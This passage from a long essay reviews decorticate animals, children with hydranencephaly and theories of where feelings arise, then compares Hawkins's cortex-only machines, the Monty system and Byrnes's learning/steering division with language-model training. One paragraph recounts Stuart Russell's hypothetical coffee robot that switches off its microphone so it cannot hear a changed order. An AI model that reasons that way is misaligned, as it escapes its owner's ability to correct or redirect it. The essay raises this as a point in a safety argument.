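Researchers have also studied brains that keep their deep structures but have little or no cortex, the reverse of cultured tissue, which is cortex alone. Experimenters have removed the cortex from dogs, cats and rats, and some children are born with most of theirs missing. If hunger, rage and play survive in such brains, the deep structures can produce drives by themselves, and a normal cortex may get its drives from them.

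### Goltz's dog and Bard's cats

In 1892 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that had lived for 18 months after he removed nearly all of its cortex. It slept and woke, walked about its cage and grew restless when it had not eaten. It swallowed ordinary meat but spat out meat soaked in bitter quinine, and it growled and snapped when anyone picked it up.

The dog could not look for food, so its keepers had to hold food to its mouth. It never seemed to recognise anyone or show pleasure. It fought whenever they lifted it out of its cage, although they did this every day to feed it. Goltz's operations had also damaged the striatum, so the missing cortex may not explain all of these failures.

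In 1925 the physiologists Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton found that cats behaved as if enraged soon after losing the cortex. The cats arched their backs, lashed their tails, clawed and bit. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage", partly because they doubted that a cat could feel anger without a cortex. Unlike ordinary rage, it could start at a harmless touch and stopped soon after the touch did. The cats did not direct it at anything, and some bit themselves.

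Cannon's student Philip Bard looked for the source of this rage in 1928 by removing more of the brain in some cats than in others. Cats still showed the rage after losing the cortex, the striatum and the front of the hypothalamus. When the cut also disconnected the rear of the hypothalamus, they no longer produced a coordinated rage. These cats lived only a short time after surgery, but in 1958 Bard and Martin Macht described cats that had survived for weeks without a hypothalamus and could hiss, growl and strike if provoked strongly enough. The midbrain and hindbrain can evidently produce parts of the reaction, and the hypothalamus seems to make it easier to trigger and better organised.

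Later work also changed the explanation of why the cats were so easily enraged. In 1948 Bard and Vernon Mountcastle removed only the neocortex, leaving the amygdala and the older kinds of cortex in place. These cats became unusually placid, and turned savage only after a second operation on the older tissue. So the amygdala and its neighbours provide some of the restraint on rage driven by the hypothalamus. Cannon and Britton's cats had lost these structures along with the neocortex.

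### Rats that still play

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist of animal emotions, studied rats that had lost the cortex soon after birth. Young rats play by wrestling, and one often pins the other on its back. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues reported in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994) that pairs without a cortex pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs, and more briefly. But their play looked essentially normal, and they were just as vigorous on a platform that measured movement.

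Young rats without a cortex still play, but they pin each other less often. *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* (1992) attributes this to a change in how they defend themselves. They use the defences of adult rats, which lead to fewer pins, and normal rats come to defend themselves in a similar way as they grow up. The cortex may therefore restrain these adult defences in young rats and so prolong their wrestling.

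Rats without a cortex also groom, swim, mate and raise pups, though less skilfully than other rats. They build poor nests and do not hoard food. In 1984 Ian Whishaw and Bryan Kolb tested such rats in a pool of cloudy water. The rats learned to swim to a platform they could see. They could not learn to find a hidden platform that stayed in one place, which normal rats do using landmarks around the room. They had a reason to escape and could learn a simple way to do it, but could not work out where they were.

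Animals without a cortex can also learn from reward. In 1973 Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed almost everything above the thalamus in rats, including the cortex and striatum. Whenever a rat made a particular small movement, the researchers passed a brief current through its hypothalamus, and the rat began to make that movement more often. The current must have acted as a reward on what was left of the brain.

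Animals without a cortex will work for something, so they have rewards by Rolls's definition. Their goals seem to be limited mostly to what they need or sense at the moment. They do badly at tasks that depend on something absent, such as hoarding food for later or swimming to a place they cannot see.

### Children with hydranencephaly

In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres die before birth, often because of a stroke, and fluid fills the space. The review *Hydranencephaly* gives a rate of about one in 5,000 continuing pregnancies, though doctors often confuse it with similar conditions. The thalamus, basal ganglia and midbrain usually survive. In some children, parts of the lower frontal, temporal and occipital lobes also survive.

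Many doctors have assumed that children without a cortex are in a vegetative state. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four of them at home and judged all four to be conscious. The Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker then joined an internet group for their families. By his own account, quoted in Solms's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he read more than 26,000 of the group's messages. In October 2004 he also spent a week with five of the families on a trip to Disney World and filmed the children, who were aged ten months to five years. According to Bower's *Consciousness in the Raw*, they were missing roughly 80 per cent of the brain.

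In *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*, Solms and Panksepp (2012) quote Merker's description of children without a cortex. They smile and laugh when pleased, and fuss, cry or arch their backs when they dislike something. When a familiar adult plays with them, they can go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some kick hanging trinkets to make a noise or use a switch to start a favourite toy, and look pleased when it works. Merker thought they had learned that their actions caused these effects.

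### Merker's case for the brainstem

Merker used these observations in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) to argue that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness. His argument starts from the problem that every moving animal must decide what to turn towards, what to do and which of its needs matters most, and each decision depends on the others. For example, a thirsty animal that hears a predator near the water must weigh its thirst against the danger before it can choose a direction.

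Merker proposes that a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon brings these three decisions together. The superior colliculus, in the midbrain roof, combines sight, hearing and touch to direct movements of the eyes, head and body. Its connections with the hypothalamus and the substantia nigra allow the animal's needs and choice of action to influence these movements. It also connects with the periaqueductal grey, a column of midbrain cells that coordinates reactions to pain and threat. The cortex can process a great deal at once, but an animal can only do one thing at a time, and in Merker's account the brainstem narrows the options. An animal that lost its cortex would then have a much poorer picture of the world but would still have some experience.

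Solms and Panksepp also cite the neurosurgeons Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who removed large areas of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic. The patients stayed conscious and lost only certain kinds of information. This shows that none of those areas is individually necessary for consciousness, but the patients all still had a lot of cortex.

### What caregivers reported

Merker and Barb Aleman, who founded the families' support group, later collected observations more systematically. For Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, 108 caregivers answered questions about the behaviour of a child with hydranencephaly. These are some of the results:

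| Question | Caregivers who answered yes |
|---|---|
| Does your child feel pain? | 96% |
| Can your child hear? | 93% |
| Does your child know you and your immediate family? | 91% |
| Does your child smile? | 89% |
| Can your child call attention to him/herself? | 67% |
| Does your child anticipate or expect events? | 37% |
| Can your child activate switches purposefully? | 31% |
| Can your child see? | 31%, with another 39% answering "sometimes" |
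| Can your child make choices? | 27% |
| Does your child reach for objects that nobody has offered? | 22% |
| Have you ever seen your child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 9% |

Of 98 caregivers who described the child's general mood, 58 chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", while two could not tell.

Aleman and Merker put most weight on answers that at least three quarters of caregivers shared. On that basis, a typical child is aware of its surroundings, tells family from strangers, smiles, cries and reacts to pain. The evidence for initiative is weaker. Most of these children have severe movement problems like those of cerebral palsy, so a child who never reaches for a toy may not want it or may be unable to reach. The clearest sign of initiative was calling for attention, usually with the voice. Caregivers said the children did this most often in social situations, such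 as when the family was in another room, and less often because of hunger or a wet nappy, so if the caregivers are right, some of the children want company.

Aleman recruited from forums used by about 200 families. The sample may not be typical, because parents who see signs of awareness may be keener to join such a group and answer over 400 questions. Aleman and Merker cite an institutionalised woman with hydranencephaly who appeared to be in a vegetative state. They suggest that such people may need familiar company and constant care to develop or show these abilities, but she may also have had more severe brain damage.

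They argue that the parents were not just seeing what they hoped to see. Most parents would be glad of a hug or a kiss, yet 74 per cent said their child gave neither. Caregivers also correctly reported that the children's sight was worse than their hearing, as expected from the anatomy of the condition. This is a good reply to the charge that parents exaggerate what the children can do, but it is less useful against the charge that they misread smiles, because a parent can report a smile accurately and still be wrong about its cause.

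### Leftover cortex, early rewiring and reflexes

*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* objects that a frontal lobe remnant visible on one child's scan might be producing the child's awareness. Solms and Panksepp reply that the surviving islands are scarred, cut off from the thalamus and "completely non-functional". Aleman and Merker, who know the children better, are more cautious. They say the remnants vary greatly and it is usually unclear how well they work.

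Aleman and Merker's reply is more convincing. The surviving cortex often includes visual areas in the occipital lobe, but hardly ever the auditory cortex. Yet the children hear well and see badly, the opposite of what we would expect if the remnants explained their abilities. The hearing pathways in the brainstem are intact, while the damage often affects the optic nerve. This is good evidence that the children hear without using the cortex, but it does not rule out a role for a frontal remnant in their emotions. The animal experiments are more useful on that question because researchers can examine the brain after death to check what the surgeon left.

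A second objection is that a brain without a cortex from the start may develop differently, with its brainstem taking on functions it would not normally have. Merker accepts that this may matter. But Coppola, in *What gives rise to human consciousness?*, points out that animals operated on as adults can behave much like those operated on early. Sudden loss of cortex can also disrupt deeper structures that could otherwise function. In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual cortex from one side of the brain in cats, which then ignored everything in the opposite half of their visual field. When he also damaged the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, the cats turned towards things there again. Their midbrain could guide them by sight, but the first injury had upset the balance between its two sides.

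The strongest opposing evidence comes from people who lose cortex as adults. Widespread damage, such as after a cardiac arrest, can leave a person in a lasting vegetative state, with no sign of the laughter and play that Merker saw in children with hydranencephaly. But such injuries rarely affect only the cortex. In 1994 Hannah Kinney and colleagues examined the brain of Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman who had spent ten years in a vegetative state, and found the most severe damage in the thalamus, which children with hydranencephaly usually keep. It is therefore unclear whether an adult who lost only the cortex would be like these children.

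The children smile at familiar voices, go still for strangers and call out when left alone. The hardest objection to answer is that crying and smiling could be reflexes with no feeling behind them, as sham rage seemed to Cannon. But the children's behaviour is more selective than sham rage, and is difficult to explain as a fixed response to a touch or a noise.

Aleman and Merker also point to "absences", in which a child stares blankly for seconds or minutes. Of 61 caregivers, 53 found it easy to tell when the child was back, and Aleman and Merker argue that the child can only be returning to consciousness. But the caregivers saw the child become responsive again, and it is disputed whether responsiveness without a cortex involves feeling.

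The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* proposes checking whether children without a cortex have both non-REM sleep and something like REM sleep, in which people often dream. Finding both would count as evidence that the children have experiences. This test looks too easy to pass, because Michel Jouvet showed around 1960 that cats still have the basic signs of REM sleep when only the lower brainstem is left to produce them. The review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* says that there is currently no reliable access to what animals feel, and the same is true of children who cannot speak.

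### Two men who lost cortex linked to feeling

Adults with less extensive damage can describe their feelings. The neuroanatomist Bud Craig argued that people become aware of their feelings in the insula, and brain scans show activity there during nearly every kind of emotion. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, tested this idea with a man who had lost the insula on both sides to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. He still had feelings of every kind they examined.

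Solms and Panksepp reprint part of an interview with a patient of Damasio's who had the same damage. When the interviewer asked what he would say if his mind were really somebody else's, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place. He clearly had a sense of himself and a sense of humour, but a conversation like this is better evidence of self-awareness than of emotion.

The same virus destroyed even more in a patient known as Roger, who fell ill at 28. He lost the whole amygdala on both sides, 99 per cent of the anterior cingulate cortex and 90 per cent of the insula. He has severe memory loss and cannot smell or taste, but his intelligence, language and attention are normal. Scans of healthy people in pain show activity in all three regions, and many researchers thought these regions made pain unpleasant. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness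 of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested whether Roger could still suffer.

On four separate days, Roger put a hand behind a curtain, first into water at a comfortable 33 °C and then into water at 0 °C. Nobody told him which water was coming. He rated either how strong the pain was or how much it bothered him, and the researchers reminded him every 30 seconds which he was rating because he would forget.

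He suffered more than most people. His ratings reached the maximum in three of the four cold-water trials and 8.7 out of 10 in the other. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He shouted and his heart sped up. A coder who did not know which water he was in rated his expressions of pain about as intense as other people's. In warm water he showed no pain and made jokes.

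The comparison group's average age was 29 and Roger was 55, so it is uncertain how unusual his sensitivity was. But there is little doubt that the cold water hurt and that he minded. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions normally help people control pain, which would explain his outbursts.

Roger still had most of his cortex, including a strip next to the left anterior cingulate and all the areas that register touch except one on the right. His brain had also had 27 years to reorganise. Feinstein and colleagues tried to scan him to find out which regions were responding, but he could not keep still while in pain. His case shows that suffering can occur without the three regions that researchers had most often linked to it, but not that it can occur without any cortex.

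### Where feelings arise

Researchers in this field all agree that severe damage to the upper brainstem can abolish consciousness. According to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, they disagree about whether the structures beneath the cortex are only its power supply or can sustain basic consciousness themselves.

Panksepp and Mark Solms, a South African neuropsychologist, take the second view. Their main evidence is that animals will work to switch on electrical stimulation at some places beneath the cortex and to avoid it at others, even after the cortex has gone. They argue in *Reconciling cognitive and affective neuroscience perspectives* (Panksepp, Lane and colleagues, 2017) that a reward works because it feels good. They regard the periaqueductal grey as the most important site, because it takes less current to produce emotional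 behaviour there than anywhere else. They also describe the cortex as unconscious in itself in their 2012 paper. They think it turns fleeting feelings into stable perceptions and ideas, so that a person can feel a certain way about a particular thing.

Damasio gives the cortex a larger role. He suggests that feelings arise first in the brainstem, which receives signals from the body, and that the cortex then repeats them and connects them to imagination and decisions.

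*When does consciousness arise?* (April 2026), co-written by Solms, is the newest statement of the subcortical view. It argues that arousal alone is not enough for experience, and that the periaqueductal grey makes waking life feel good or bad. Because the periaqueductal grey and the structures that produce arousal develop early, the paper suggests that a fetus may have simple feelings by the last third of pregnancy. As evidence for the role of the periaqueductal grey, it cites animals that stayed awake after damage to it but stared blankly and stopped expressing emotion. However, the periaqueductal grey also helps to control cries, flight and freezing, so these animals may still have had feelings but been unable to show them.

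The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks circuits beneath the cortex detect threats and organise defence without producing any experience. He and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that a person feels afraid only when the cortex forms a further representation of what is happening in the brain and body. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett similarly thinks the cortex constructs emotions by using concepts to interpret bodily arousal.

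In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Rolls gives a different reason for involving the cortex. When a plan with several steps fails, a person has to think about the plan to find the faulty step. Rolls proposes that thinking about one's own thoughts in this way feels like something, and that emotions become conscious when the system that does this thinking processes them. He points to connections between the orbitofrontal cortex and language areas in people. Those connections could explain how people think and talk about rewards, but they do not show that feeling a reward depends on them. His theory also requires something like grammar, which would make feeling unlikely in a child with hydranencephaly and doubtful in a healthy rat.

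LeDoux's theory faces a similar difficulty. A reviewer of his recent book, *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human*, asks why representing a mental state a second time should be anything more than further cognition.

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "emotion" for different things. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* separates emotional states, which organise behaviour, from emotional experiences and from concepts of emotion. S.M., for example, lacks much of the state of fear but still has the concept. There is little dispute about the states. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, LeDoux and Brown accept that subcortical circuits drive behaviour. The case for drives that do not depend on the cortex therefore holds even if Panksepp and Solms are wrong about feelings. The cortex may also generate some drives of its own, a possibility that studies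 of animals without a cortex cannot rule out.

The subcortical view explains the children's moods, the rats' play and the rewards that work without a cortex more simply than its rivals do. LeDoux has to treat all of these as behaviour without experience. That is possible, but he must then explain why the same behaviour comes with feelings in everyone who can report them. Roger's pain is evidence against theories that place suffering in the insula or cingulate, but not against LeDoux's, which relies more on the prefrontal cortex.

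The cortical view better explains cases in which behaviour does not match reported experience. Healthy people squeeze a grip harder for larger sums of money even when they cannot identify the sums. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine have argued that drugs that make rodents less timid often do disappointingly little to reduce people's feelings of anxiety. This would be expected if timid behaviour and felt anxiety depended on partly different circuits. Some patients with damage to the front of the insula cannot feel disgust, and Solms and Panksepp accept that the insula contributes to that particular feeling.

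In their 2017 exchange, Panksepp and Solms agreed with Ryan Smith and Richard Lane, who favour the cortical view, that the main open question is whether activity beneath the cortex is enough for feeling or only necessary for it. A report from an adult who temporarily lost all cortical activity and then recovered might not settle this, because remembering an experience well enough to describe it later probably requires the cortex. Such a person might report nothing even after feeling a great deal.

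## Machines modelled on the neocortex alone

Children without a cortex seem to want company and dislike pain, but can do little planning to get company or avoid pain. Hawkins expects that a machine copying only the cortex would instead have extensive knowledge but no desires. His research group has built an early machine of this kind, called Monty, so researchers can check part of his argument against working software. Language models are another point of comparison because they first learn only to predict text and are later trained with reward.

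### Hawkins's map argument

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins argues that the neocortex produces almost everything people call intelligence, including vision, language and mathematics, by learning a model of the world. He compares this model to a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town but "has no motivations on its own" and is equally useful for good and bad purposes. A machine with a copy of the neocortex would therefore have only the motives its designers added.

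Hawkins expects designers to give such machines some motives, since robots sent to build a base on Mars would be useless if they lay in the sun all day. He illustrates how motives and knowledge combine in people with an imagined conversation between the cortex and the "old brain". When the old brain is hungry, the cortex remembers two places that used to have food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and describes both calmly. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that make the cortex drop the plan to cross the field. The experiments on hunger in mice fit this account well, because activating the hunger neurons of well-fed mice made them use what they already knew about food.

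The example does not explain how the old brain recognises a tiger. People learn what tigers are during their lives, so evolution could not have fixed in advance which cells in the cortex would store that knowledge. Those cells must somehow be linked to the circuits for fear. S.M. seems to lack this link because she has no working amygdala, which is why she could call snakes dangerous and still want to stroke them. A machine with a map and a simple source of motives would need a similar link.

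Hawkins also describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and recommends that people do this. If the cortex is only a map, it is unclear what would motivate it to thwart anything. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, suggests that the hypothalamus and brainstem react to thoughts, and that the cortex can present one plan in several ways. The thought of going to the gym may be unappealing, but the thought of going to the gym and getting healthy may be appealing enough to get someone out of the house. In his account, the cortex finds the more appealing description, but the reward still comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

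Byrnes disagrees that a machine would have only the motives its designers chose. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee and its owner is about to ask for tea instead. The robot can foresee that it will never fetch the coffee if it hears the new order, so switching off its microphone becomes a good plan, even though nobody gave it the goal of ignoring people. Adding one simple motive to a good map can therefore produce several others. The example does not refute the map argument, because a robot with no goals at all would have no reason to switch off its microphone.

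### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty is named after Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist who argued that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic unit, the cortical column. A column is a narrow group of cells running through the layers of the cortex. Monty copies this design with "learning modules", each of which can learn and recognise whole objects (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024, *The Thousand Brains Project*).

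A module receives information from one small patch at a time, as if it were looking through a straw or feeling an object with one fingertip. It recognises an object like this:

1. The sensor reports the location of the patch, the angle of the surface and features such as its colour.
2. The module lists the objects it knows, along with the positions and orientations that could explain what the sensor found.
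3. The sensor moves. For each candidate, the module calculates where on the object the sensor should now be and what it should find there.
4. Candidates that predict correctly gain evidence, and those that predict badly lose it.
5. The process repeats until one candidate is far enough ahead.

Several modules can also share their evidence, which makes recognition faster. A separate motor system moves the sensor. Clay and colleagues compare this system to structures beneath the cortex, so Monty is not strictly modelled on the cortex alone, but the system has no counterpart to hunger, fear or arousal.

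A module can also choose where the sensor should go next. It sends the motor system a "goal-state", which is a target position and orientation. To choose one, it lays its model of the leading candidate over its model of the runner-up and finds the point on the first that is furthest from anything on the second. If the points on the leading candidate are *x*ᵢ and those on the runner-up are *y*ⱼ, it picks the *i* that gives the largest value of

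minⱼ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖,

which is the distance from *x*ᵢ to the nearest *y*ⱼ. If the candidates are a mug and a soup can, this point is on the mug's handle. The sensor moves there, and whatever it finds favours one candidate over the other.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty in a simulation with 77 household objects. Monty identified 98.6 per cent correctly from angles it had seen during training. The researchers then added noise, used unfamiliar angles and compared versions of Monty with and without goal-states. Goal-states raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and reduced the median number of steps to reach a confident answer from 30 to 28. The improvement was small, partly because both versions already had a simple built-in rule for following curved edges.

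Monty learned all this without reward. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* compares this to Edward Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of mazes without rewards. However, the researchers gave Monty the name and orientation of each object during training. The project intends Monty to learn without such labels, but the 2025 experiments did not test whether it can.

### Where Monty's goals come from

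Goal-states seem hard to reconcile with the map argument, because they come from the modules that represent the cortex. In a reply on the project's forum, *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a team member explains that every learning module can generate goal-states, and tentatively links this ability to layer 5 of the cortical column. If so, the cortex produces goals across its whole surface.

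But these goals are all means to an end. A module sends the sensor to the mug's handle because Monty's designers wrote a rule for telling similar objects apart and decided that recognising the object would count as success. Clay and colleagues give a longer example, in which a person wants more energy. A module that models alertness sets the goal of making coffee. It passes this goal to a module that models the kitchen, which uses one that models coffee machines, until the goal is simple enough for the motor system to carry out. The chain starts with what Clay and colleagues call an "innate requirement", and they do not describe a module that could produce one.

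Monty's first goal therefore comes from its designers, as Hawkins's argument predicts. But the rule for reducing uncertainty is itself a narrow purpose, and the designers put it in the learning module, not the motor system. The project also considers Monty's workings compatible with the idea of acting to reduce surprise, which Kagan and colleagues used to explain how cultured neurons learned Pong. If real cortical columns contain such a rule, the cortex has a built-in drive to find things out. Monty cannot show whether they do, because its designers included the rule for its usefulness.

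Monty has also had little opportunity to show that it wants anything. In the 2025 experiments it recognised single, motionless objects and could not change anything in its surroundings. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, extended it to moving objects, using simulated boxes that looked identical but had different weights hidden inside. After a few throws, Monty could identify a box from how it flew. But the simulator threw the boxes, and Monty still only had to recognise them. Monty has shown no ambitions, but this is weak evidence that a more capable machine of its kind would have none.

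### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that motivation is separate from intelligence, but he divides the brain in a different place:

| | Learning part | Steering part |
|---|---|---|
| Main structures | Cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| At birth | Produces almost nothing useful | Works largely as evolution built it |
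| Main contribution | A world model, plans and skills | Reflexes, innate drives and rewards |
| Share of the human brain | More than 90 per cent | Less than 10 per cent |

Byrnes rejects MacLean's triune brain. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both parts, so this division does not depend on which is older. In his view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's learn in similar ways, but their steering parts reward different things, so a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to win respect.

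The steering part cannot understand ideas such as respect, so Byrnes has to solve the problem raised by Hawkins's tiger. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, he proposes that the learning part contains hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one response that the steering part is about to produce, such as fear, tears or goosebumps. If a tiger's roar frightens a child by reflex, an assessor learns which activity in the child's cortex came just before the fear. When the thought of a tiger later produces the same activity, the assessor predicts fear, and the steering part can respond without understanding what a tiger is.

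Byrnes expects most of these circuits to be in the striatum and related structures, and he thinks the amygdala does similar work. This is consistent with the anatomical findings of Swanson and Petrovich, who regarded part of the amygdala as striatum and much of the rest as cortex. It also fits the case of S.M., who lacked the link between seeing a threat and fearing it but could still panic.

Kaskan and colleagues' results in monkeys fit less well with the idea that the amygdala mainly learns associations. Losing the amygdala affected the monkeys' interest in predators and other monkeys more than their interest in learned rewards, when the opposite would be more natural if that idea were right. The experiment was too small to make this a strong objection, but it suggests that some of what the amygdala does is innate.

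Songbirds provide evidence that the brain can compute rewards from learned knowledge. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Byrnes's theory as a whole is much less certain. The Asterisk article, which is sympathetic to him, says he has not fully worked out where the Thought Assessors are or how they operate.

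### Which drives intelligence needs

Hawkins treats drives as something a designer can add to a finished intelligence. Byrnes thinks a few of them have to be there from the start, or the intelligence will never develop. His main example is curiosity. A newborn knows too little to seek information for a purpose, so something has to make exploring rewarding in itself. Once a system knows a lot, it could probably do without this drive, because it will have learned that finding things out helps it get whatever else it wants.

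Some of his evidence comes from machines that learn to play video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make many correct moves in a row before scoring, and early programs that learned only from the score made no progress. Programs did much better once researchers also rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations, so curiosity is evidently very useful to a machine that learns from reward. Monty succeeded with a built-in rule for moving its sensor, so a designer can get some of the same benefit without a reward.

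Byrnes worries that a machine driven only by curiosity might study patterns in clouds for ever and ignore people and technology. He suspects it would also need a drive to pay attention to certain things, such as faces and speech.

One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from the organisation of the cortex itself. Byrnes answered that learning from prediction errors is different from wanting to reduce them. The cortex adjusts automatically when a prediction fails, whereas wanting to reduce errors would affect what a person does. People also seek out novelty rather than spending their days in dark rooms, where everything is predictable. Byrnes usually thinks it makes more sense to count the circuits that produce curiosity in the steering part, but he accepts that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. This matters for Hawkins's argument because, if the cortex generates curiosity by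 itself, a faithful copy of it would have at least one motive that nobody added.

Byrnes thinks general intelligence does not need social instincts such as guilt, sympathy and a sense of fairness. He points to highly capable people with little conscience, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but are not moved by it. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia and S.M., whose social instincts seem to differ from most people's and from each other's. He says S.M. more or less lacks negative social emotions, but this is too strong, since she has felt angry and upset with people who attacked her.

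These examples show that a person can do without some particular social instinct. It does not follow that an infant with no social instincts could learn as much, because all these people had some interest in others and grew up among people who talked to them. Byrnes partly allows for this by listing attention to people and language among the drives a developing intelligence might need.

### The argument from cell types

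New maps of the mouse brain offer a different kind of evidence for the division. Researchers recorded which genes are active in millions of individual cells and used this to group the cells into types. They found the greatest variety in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most types, and one estimated that it might have 1,000.

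*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) explains this with the same learning and steering parts. A general learning system can grow by repeating a few kinds of cell, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without rewriting its code. Innate behaviours, however, need separate circuits. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in coordination with breathing.

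The review describes the difference with a power law. If a region has *N* neurons, the number of types is roughly

T = c × N^b,

where *c* and *b* are constants. In the learning part *b* is less than 1, and in the steering part it is more than 1. As an invented example, take two regions, one with four times as many neurons as the other. If *b* is 0.5, the larger region has twice as many types, and if *b* is 1.5, it has eight times as many.

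The review also describes the steering part as the brain's reward function, the rule that determines what counts as success. It compares this to a chess program that receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing and learns all its strategy from that. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering part can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness. In people, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame and extreme generosity. The review therefore counts compassion and curiosity as innate drives along with hunger, whereas Hawkins's "old brain" can sound like a source of crude urges only. Rats can play without a cortex, which supports the review's broader view of innate drives.

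The variety of cell types is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits, but much weaker evidence that those circuits set goals. Circuits for breathing or swallowing also need specialised cells, and the retina has dozens of cell types although it processes images rather than setting goals. Counting types is also not enough to show where the steering part ends and the learning part begins. The thalamus is among the most varied regions, yet the review does not include it in the steering part, and Byrnes puts some of it in the learning part.

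### Can the cortex be separated from its loops?

In a 2021 online discussion of Hawkins's book, a reader who had studied neuroscience objected that nobody could safely separate the cortex from the rest of the brain. The reader described the brain as thousands of small loops, each running from a patch of cortex through the basal ganglia, hindbrain and cerebellum and back to the same patch. In this view, the striatum selects thoughts as well as movements and the cerebellum makes both run smoothly, so a machine without these loops would lack part of the thinking process.

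The objection is serious for Hawkins. The professor with athymhormia had an intact cortex but almost never started anything, and LD's damaged basal ganglia left him with lasting trouble working out rules. The objection affects Byrnes less, because he already groups the striatum and cerebellum with the cortex in the learning part. But the loops also pass through the pallidum, which the cell-type review puts in the steering part. Damage to either the striatum or the pallidum can cause the same loss of initiative, so a boundary between them looks artificial.

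Some loops matter more than others. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She walked unsteadily and had slurred speech and mild mental impairment, but she was married and had a daughter. Her case suggests that a cortex can learn a great deal without that part of the loop, though losing a cerebellum in adulthood might be worse than developing without one.

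### Would a cortex without reward be a perfect tool?

Another reader in the same discussion asked whether an artificial cortex that learned without reward would be the perfect tool, since it would be intelligent and have no goals of its own. Byrnes replied that he had been very taken with this idea for a month or two but had lost enthusiasm, mainly because such a machine might not be very capable. He also no longer thought it would be as safe as he had hoped, and he doubted that people would be satisfied with a tool when they could have robots.

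His argument starts with how a system learns from prediction. If it predicts rain and the day is dry, it can use the error to correct its model. But suppose it predicts "I will move my arm", and this prediction makes the arm move. The prediction will always come true, so prediction error cannot show whether moving the arm was a good idea.

Byrnes thinks the same is true of thoughts. Someone stuck on a hard problem can break it into smaller ones, look for a similar problem or give up on an approach. If the system predicts that it will try a particular approach, and therefore tries it, the prediction is correct whether or not the approach works. Something else has to favour the approaches that work, and he thinks reward does this. A system without reward might answer easily when a solution comes straight to mind, as he thought GPT-3 did, but it would not learn how to work through a difficult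 problem. He was not certain of this, and did not want to discourage others from looking for a way round this limitation.

The argument applies best to a system that has to discover its own methods. A system that learns by predicting what people will do can copy good methods from people who already have them. For example, if it predicts that a mathematician will try induction and the mathematician draws a diagram, the prediction is wrong and the system can learn from the error. Language models learn this way.

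### What language models learn from prediction

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word), and training reduces the surprise of the one that actually came next. The theory behind DishBrain uses the same measure of surprise. This training produces a base model, which developers usually train further with reward, for example by raising the probability of answers that people prefer or that pass an automated check.

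If Byrnes is right, base models should be poor at problems that require several steps of reasoning, and at first they seemed to be. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave school maths problems to PaLM, a model that had learned only by prediction. It solved 18 per cent of them when the examples in the prompt showed only answers, but 57 per cent when the examples also showed the working. PaLM had a useful way of reasoning that it did not use until the prompt included worked examples, a little like the businessman who could play bridge once someone suggested a game.

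Training with reward can bring out such methods without a prompt. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a base model with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, without first showing it worked examples. Its score on a difficult maths competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and the model began to write longer solutions and reconsider its mistakes. This is the kind of learning that Byrnes had in mind. But other researchers soon found that the base model sometimes reconsidered its mistakes even before this training.

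In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues examined how much reward adds. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. The test therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, even if it rarely does.

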